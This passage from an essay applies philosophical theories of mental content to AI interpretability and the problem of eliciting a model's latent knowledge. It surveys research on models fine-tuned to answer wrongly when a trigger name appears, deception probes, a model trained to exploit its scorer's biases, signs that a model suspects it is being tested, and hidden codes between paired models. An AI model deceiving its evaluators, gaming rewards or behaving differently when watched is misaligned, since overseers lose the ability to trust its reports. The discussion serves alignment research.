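By Harding's criteria, this is good evidence that the network represents the layout of something, but no real room or street was photographed. Chen and colleagues got their labels by running two other networks on the finished pictures, one to find the main object and one to estimate depth. A flat painting with convincing perspective would have received the same labels as a photograph of a real street. The activations could therefore represent how deep the picture looks. Millikan's theory also seems to favor this content, since the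 later layers only need to produce a picture like the ones in the training data.

### Gravity and speed in videos

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to networks that generate video. The researchers improved on labels taken from finished pictures by using a physics simulator, which records the true speed of every ball and the strength of gravity. They made 200 videos of each kind of scene, added noise to them, and ran them through three video generators.

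A single frame doesn't show how strong gravity is. The generators work on a compressed version of the video in which each slice combines several frames. Probes predicted gravity poorly from a single slice (R² of 0.07 to 0.12), but much better from the generators' activations for the same slice (0.41 to 0.81). Activations for the small region around the ball were more informative than an average over the whole scene. Kneifl and colleagues also pushed the activations along a probe's direction for "rolling right". This made many balls roll right that would otherwise have rolled left, and it worked more often than asking for a ball rolling right in the text prompt.

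Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, trained probes to tell ordinary videos from physically impossible ones. The probes were most accurate on the activations of a video generator called WAN, at about 81%. On the compressed videos that the generators receive as input, the probes did no better than chance. The probes succeeded on the activations even though such generators often produce videos that break the same physical laws.

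In both papers, the networks put physical information already in the input into a form that a linear probe can use, as the later layer did for the encrypted camera. Both papers describe this information as something the network constructs and the input lacks, but that can't be true of mutual information, because the data-processing inequality implies that processing an input can't add any.

A network can carry usable information about gravity without representing gravity. When the camera stays in the same place, the strength of gravity determines how sharply a ball's path curves on the screen, so a probe could succeed by detecting the curve. Changing the viewpoint helps to separate gravity from the curve. Kneifl and colleagues tested their probes on new backgrounds, objects and camera angles, adjusting only the scale and offset of the probes' outputs. The probes did well overall on two of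 the generators and poorly on the third, and new camera angles were the hardest change. Kneifl and colleagues also note that their probes read physical states and don't test whether the laws connecting those states hold inside the network. The successful edits concerned only the direction of rolling, so the evidence for gravity is only correlational.

### When the network needs more than one view

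Brodjian and colleagues also built Rayworld, which is closer to the vault. Two discs move in straight lines across a flat space, and an observer sees them along a single row of rays. The network receives only this one-dimensional image and has to predict the next one.

Probes decoded the discs' positions and velocities from the activations fairly well, with scores of about 0.85 to 0.91. But when Brodjian and colleagues moved the activations along the probes' directions to put a disc somewhere else, the predicted image barely changed to match. Edits made with the inverse map did work, but only from about the third layer onward, where a rough version of the next image had already appeared. Brodjian and colleagues therefore suspect that the network shifts its recent images along and gradually refines them, without forming a separate map of where the discs are.

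The argument about the vault predictor's later layers would lead us to expect this. On a covariation theory, the activations could still be about the discs' positions, because a probe can read those positions from them. They are more plausibly about the image on a theory based on use.

To explain the result, Brodjian and colleagues use the idea of a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

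P(o | x, u) = P(o | x′, u) for every u

where o is the future observations and u is any sequence of future inputs from outside, such as where someone will point the camera. If the camera never moves, two arrangements of discs that will always look the same from that spot can share a state. If it may move anywhere, the network has to keep them apart.

They tested this by rendering each image from a different viewpoint. The network had to fix its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, then produce the image from that state alone. In a version with eight rays, the score for editing along the linear probe's directions rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The score for a second method, which used a non-linear probe, rose from −0.07 to +0.42. The improvement disappeared when the network had access to its whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

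I find this the most useful of these experiments for the question of the vault, because the researchers changed what the later layers needed and kept the rest of the set-up similar. The loss still compared only images, but the network's state became easier to edit as a map of the discs. Someone who thinks the state represents images could reply that the new state represents how things would look from every possible viewpoint, but that reply has the same drawback as the phenomenalists' translations.

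### A ball that goes out of sight

An object can also be present without its image, as when it passes behind something. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this case with V-JEPA 2, a model that has an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns video into activations, and the predictor fills in the activations for parts of the video that the encoder hasn't received. Xie and Alanwar made pairs of videos that differed only in whether a ball was still present in a hidden region, and checked which of the two the predictor's output was closer to.

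When the ball disappeared from view, the answer from the middle-sized version of the model was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this had dropped to 0%. For a stationary ball, the figure averaged 41%. The answers still contained a faint trace of the moving ball, but it was too weak to decide the comparison.

After a box had closed over a ball, a probe could still read the box's contents from the encoder's activations for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the video. But once the box had been closed for half a second, the same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs. A covariation theory could therefore count the encoder's activations as representing the hidden ball, while a theory that requires the predictor to use that information could not, at least in these scenes.

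Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for another 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which a ball entered a box that later opened. Afterwards its answers favored the ball 100% of the time, up from 5%. In these scenes the hidden ball affects a later image, as the real diamond affects the second frame in the two-frame vault, so training rewards keeping track of it. The same training raised the model's score on a standard test of intuitive physics from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did training on scenes without boxes. The test score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model keeps track of hidden objects.

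### Predicting sensors that someone has tampered with

The vault's owner needs to know whether the diamond is really there or the sensor readings merely suggest it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this problem into a test for language models. It presents four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. A model first learns to predict the measurements. Researchers then take the cases in which every measurement is positive and try to use the model to tell whether the outcome really occurred or tampering produced the readings.

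The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the collections but fell short of the highest possible score. This suggests that a model trained to predict measurements can retain at least some of the information that distinguishes an outcome from the appearance of one. On a covariation theory, this is some evidence that the model's internal variables have content about the outcome.

It is weaker evidence on a theory that bases content on use. The correct predictions are the same in both cases, so changing an activation from "real" to "tampered" might not change the model's output. The model would have a use for the distinction if it helped with other predictions, for example because tampering sometimes affects only some of the sensors. On Ryder's theory, the activation would be equivocal if tampering had often made the measurements agree during training.

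### Models that give wrong answers on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. This separated the facts from what the models said. They then trained probes on questions without "Bob" and tested them on questions with it.

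Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually picked out the correct answer even when the model went on to give the wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the scores for truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a score for how often true answers ranked above false ones was 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.3 in untruthful ones, closing 89% of the gap would raise the lower score to 0.3 + 0.89 × 0.6 = 0.83. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the method closed 75% of the gap.

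So these activations don't simply represent the answer the model is about to give. A function-based theory can also explain why they contain the correct answer, since the model has to use the same weights to answer questions without Bob's name. But a well-informed person would give the correct answer too, so the probe might be detecting what such a person would say. The harder questions test this only if they include some that the person would get wrong.

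Researchers would also have to show that the model uses the correct answer when Bob asks. It might compute the correct answer and then alter it, or it might compute Bob's mistake separately and leave the correct answer unused. Even in the second case, the activation could have the function of carrying the correct answer.

### Looking for truth itself

Other researchers have looked for one direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones on any subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods and found that they failed to generalize in very basic ways, for example to negated sentences. Negation is a good test because it reverses a sentence's truth while keeping most of its words. A probe that had only learned that "Paris" goes with "France" would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

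One of those methods, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2022. It presents each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe p to minimize

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. The hope was that truth would be the main property to fit this pattern, since exactly one of the two answers is correct.

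Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that countless other properties do so too. For any yes-or-no feature f of the question, with a value of 1 or 0, both terms are zero if p(yes) = f and p(no) = 1 − f. In one experiment, they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, and the method learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. They concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

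This is a simple version of the human simulator. Alice's opinions can be perfectly consistent, and an accuracy test would rule them out only if it included questions she got wrong.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to judge factual statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Linear probes could predict the models' "true" or "false" answers under all three. Honest and neutral instructions produced similar activations, but deceptive instructions shifted them noticeably, mainly in the early and middle layers.

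A probe that predicts the model's coming answer will match the facts when the model is honest and be wrong when it lies. To find a direction for truth, researchers therefore have to include lies in the test and check that the probe still follows the facts. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) looked for deception instead. They trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and the probes separated honest from deceptive responses well in several more realistic situations. The vault's owner could use such a probe to detect that a model is being deceptive, but not to find out where the diamond is. The probe might also fail to flag a false answer if the model had itself mistaken a fake diamond for the real one.

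## How does the choice of theory change the translation of a machine's beliefs?

Suppose the predictor has never been trained or tested on fake pictures. In every training recording, a certain activation was on when the diamond was in the room and off when it wasn't. The activation is now on, and the owner asks, "Is the diamond there?" A translator, whether a person or a program, has to turn the activation into an answer.

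The table shows the content each theory would probably assign to the activation, assuming that only the layers that draw frames use it. The last column covers the case where a fake turned the activation on tonight and the diamond is gone.

| Theory | Content | Faithful translation | Is the activation mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information, or Dretske's learning period | undecided between the diamond and its image | none yet | undecided |
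| Rupert | diamond, the only natural kind that turned it on | "There is a diamond" | yes |
| Fodor | the image, or nothing | "The camera shows a diamond", or none | no |
| Neander | something that looks like a diamond | "Something there looks like a diamond" | no |
| Millikan and Shea | the coming frame | "The camera will show a diamond" | no |
| Ryder | the diamond, if the network's function is to model hidden causes | "There is a diamond" | yes |
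| Buckner | whatever further training would make it track better | none until we know the later recordings | depends on them |

Only "There is a diamond" answers the owner's question. On Rupert's and Ryder's theories, this is a faithful translation of the predictor's state even tonight, and it is false because the state itself is mistaken. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the state is correct, and a translator who answered "yes" would have mistranslated it.

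The owner loses the diamond in both cases, but the fix is different. If the state is mistaken, a more honest reporter won't help, and the predictor needs to be trained to tell diamonds from fakes. If the translation is mistaken, the predictor may be working as it should, and the owner needs to use a different reporter or read a different activation.

A cautious translator could say, "The camera will show a diamond, and in every recording so far, a diamond was there when the camera showed one." This is true whichever theory is right. But the second half comes from someone's records of the vault, not from the predictor, and it doesn't help us determine whether tonight's plan involves tampering.

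### Could the information be enough?

Demski defines meaning as what something has been optimized to reflect, but thinks eliciting latent knowledge may be an exception, because there people may want only the information a state carries, whatever its function. This suggestion is attractive because even an activation that tracked the diamond by accident would be useful to the diamond's owner.

However, the owner still has to extract the information. Suppose two activations together record exactly which of the toy vault's four rooms is present, so they contain all the information about the diamond. The owner needs a rule that turns each pair of values into "yes" or "no", but has correct labels only for rooms without fakes, and four rules fit those labels.

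| Rule for answering "yes" | Diamond only | Neither | Diamond and fake | Fake only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is a diamond | yes | no | yes | no |
| the camera shows a diamond | yes | no | yes | yes |
| there is a diamond and no fake | yes | no | no | no |
| there is a diamond or a fake, but not both | yes | no | no | yes |

The amount of information is the same whichever rule the owner picks. If there were 20 untested kinds of room instead of two, more than a million rules would agree on every tested kind.

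Demski could answer that the right rule is the one that correctly reports whether the diamond is in the room. This standard needs no theory of content, but to apply it, the owner needs either labels for rooms with tampering or a reason to expect that a rule that works without tampering will also work with it.

Training a translation rule on the facts also scores the network and the rule together. Suppose the network misunderstands a plan, and its activations wrongly indicate that the diamond has been replaced with a fake. A faithful rule would report that the diamond is gone, and training would penalize that answer. A rule that learned to correct the network's mistakes would detect the diamond better, but it would no longer report what the network had concluded. An informational theory may therefore be enough for an owner who only wants to find the diamond, but not for someone who wants to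 know whether a system is reporting its beliefs.

### A theorem about honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty mathematically and prove limits on training for it. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables influence which others. Circles stand for chance events, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the quantity that training rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

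In the main example, an AI receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its decision is the answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't measure sunshine itself. The reward therefore can't depend on it directly, and no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward. The diamond in the vault is in the same position, since it affects the footage but the people who label the footage never see it directly.

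Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true model of the environment from the agent's own model, which stands for its beliefs. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. If o is what the agent observes and P_A is probability in the agent's own model, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if and only if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

An honest agent reports its best guess. A football referee who repeats a linesman's rare mistake is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes.

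Friedl and colleagues prove that, for a capable enough agent that observes enough to settle the question, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers could therefore try to produce honesty by rewarding true answers, but somebody has to evaluate the answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can predict, every agent that earns the highest reward will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

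Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If a training strategy doesn't favor any agent over others that do equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof generalizes the argument about the direct translator and the human simulator. An agent that gives its best guess and an agent that matches the evaluator earn the same reward throughout training, and their answers differ only where the evaluator is wrong.

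The theorem shows that honesty isn't certain, but it doesn't give a probability that training will fail. It also depends mainly on the assumption that a strategy doesn't favor one successful agent over another. The paper's abstract states the result for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior, but the theorem covers only those that meet this assumption. Gradient descent may favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and whether it favors honest ones is an empirical question.

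Developers could also look inside the agent and reward it when its answer matches its beliefs. To do this, they would have to identify those beliefs, which again raises the question of content. Friedl and colleagues set that question aside. They assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the true model, and that each question names one of these variables in a language the developers and the agent share.

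Suppose the vault's predictor gives one internal variable a 10% probability of "yes" and another, which might be about the camera's image, a 95% probability. The honest answer to the owner is "no" if the word "diamond" names the first variable and "yes" if it names the second. So we can't apply the definition of honesty until we have determined what the variables are about. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and ask what an honest answer would be when the variable in the question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

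### Systems that put activations into words

Some recent systems produce translations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. They add these activations to the oracle's own at marked positions in a prompt, then include a question such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it classified texts or answered questions about a model's instructions. In others, it predicted the words before or after those that had produced the activations.

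The oracles could then find information that the text didn't contain. When researchers asked the oracle for a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say, it named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks.

In all these tasks, researchers know the right answer, either from the text or because they trained the secret into the model. They count an oracle's answer as correct if it matches the known answer, whatever the activation represents. This is a sensible way to measure usefulness, but it doesn't solve the owner's problem. People can label answers to "Is this statement true?" only for statements they have checked, so training could still produce a human simulator.

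A natural-language autoencoder learns mostly without such labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short English text z. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation R(z). Training reduces the average of

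‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation among activations.

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, this loss does not require the text to be readable or related to what the activation means. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by another model, and later penalized it for moving away from that style.

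In one test, researchers secretly trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. The verbalizer's descriptions let an automated auditor find this motive without searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as eliciting the model's latent knowledge. But the verbalizer also makes many false claims about the text a model has read, and the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat through training.

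Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description is enough to pick out the activation. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the claim about the words alone, so the claim about the decision could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

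The same problem arises in the vault example. "There is a diamond on the pedestal" and "the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal" would lead back to the same activation if the recordings included no case where one was true and the other false, so both could get the highest score.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that two descriptions can allow different activations and still earn the same reward. For example, if an activation is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the best single guess is 0, so the accurate description "it is 1 or −1" scores no better than the false description "it is 0". Lek and colleagues instead reward the verbalizer according to the whole range of activations that fit its description, which slowed the growth of false claims in three families of models. This change wouldn't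 help choose between the two descriptions of the pedestal, because the same activations fit both.

Millikan's theory raises a less obvious worry, that reconstruction training would make the text about the activation's numbers, in a code that resembles English. In her terms, the verbalizer is the producer and the reconstructor is the consumer, and the reconstructor succeeds when the text corresponds to those numbers. Only the initial summaries and the penalty can keep the words close to their usual meanings. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes how to detect a private code between the two models by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one and comparing the scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French.

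A description meant to report what an activation represents is correct when it matches the activation's content, even if it contradicts the text. Suppose a model has confused two kings in a history it is reading. A correct description of its activation would name the wrong king, and a check against the text would count this as the verbalizer's invention. The measured rate of false claims may therefore include the model's errors as well as the verbalizer's.

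Researchers have no text against which to check claims about the model's own thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the verbalizer to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven evaluations on which the model never mentioned a test. The signs became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

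They recommend testing such a claim by editing the relevant clause, converting the edit into a change of activation, and checking whether the model's behavior changes as we would expect from the edit. This test would rule out many false descriptions, but it would not rule out either description of the pedestal if we expect both to have the same effects on the forecast.

### Content as a gloss

An activation may have no single content for a description to match, as Egan holds in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. She accepts that internal states are real and have causal roles, but denies that any special relation between a state and the world fixes what the state is about. On her view, scientists assign contents to states because doing so helps them explain something. She calls such a content a gloss, an informal commentary on a theory that could explain the system's success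 without it.

Someone explaining the frog's place in its environment might gloss its prey-catching state as "fly", while someone explaining how its visual system works might prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* adds "food" for someone explaining the frog's survival. On her view, Millikan, Neander and Shea have no disagreement to resolve here, because each gloss suits a different explanation. Once we choose a gloss, we can count the state's errors relative to it.

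Egan says we can't choose an interpretation freely. We could interpret a system's states as stock prices, for example, only if they actually followed the market. She also thinks practical considerations usually favor a distant object over its image on the retina, because the object helps to explain how an animal succeeds in its surroundings. For the predictor, they may favor the image, since it succeeds by drawing the right frames. An engineer who wants sharper video could gloss the activation as "the camera will show a diamond", while a guard could gloss it as "there is a diamond". If a fake diamond triggers the activation, the activation is correct on the engineer's gloss and mistaken on the guard's, and there is no further fact about which gloss is right.

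Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, take Egan's view to mean that the gloss describes nothing real. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a theorist's interests supplement the objective facts that help determine content. A reader of her summary objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. Egan agrees that scientists describe what they want to explain in such terms, but holds that their explanation does not need those terms.

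A translator who accepts Egan's view no longer has to find the one correct translation. They still have to establish what turns the activation on, what it affects and under which conditions anyone has checked this, and then choose words that suit the owner's purpose. The guard's gloss still depends on a correlation that people have observed only when there were no fakes, and the owner's wish to know about the diamond is not evidence that the correlation holds when there are fakes. Honesty, as Friedl and colleagues define it, would also become relative to a gloss, because the honest answer depends on which variable we call "diamond".

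### Contents that match no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a network's states have contents that are partly or wholly "alien". The network's training and conditions for success are unlike any animal's, so it may divide up the world in ways that help with prediction but match no human concept. They still expect a theory of content for networks to explain error, distinguish content from mere correlation and help predict the effects of interventions. A translator could therefore test a claim about an alien content even without a word for it.

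How much a translator can do depends on how the network's categories relate to human ones. If the network's categories are finer, as with the predictor that records what is at every position in the room, a rule can combine them into an answer about the diamond. There may be no such rule if they cut across human categories. Suppose the predictor distinguishes only "something bright that stays", "something bright that soon goes" and "nothing bright", and some fakes are permanent. Real diamonds and permanent fakes then produce the same internal state. If 90 of every 100 rooms in that state contain a diamond, the translator can report a 90% chance of a diamond, but someone must first open the vaults and count to find that rate.

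For a category with no human name, the translator could introduce a new word and teach it with examples, the way people learn technical terms. A verbalizer that began with summaries in ordinary English might instead use the nearest familiar word. It could write "diamond" for "something bright that stays", and the reconstructor could learn to recover the right activation from that word. The translation would then score well despite the mismatch, without telling the owner what they needed to know, which is that the predictor has no variable for whether the diamond is real.
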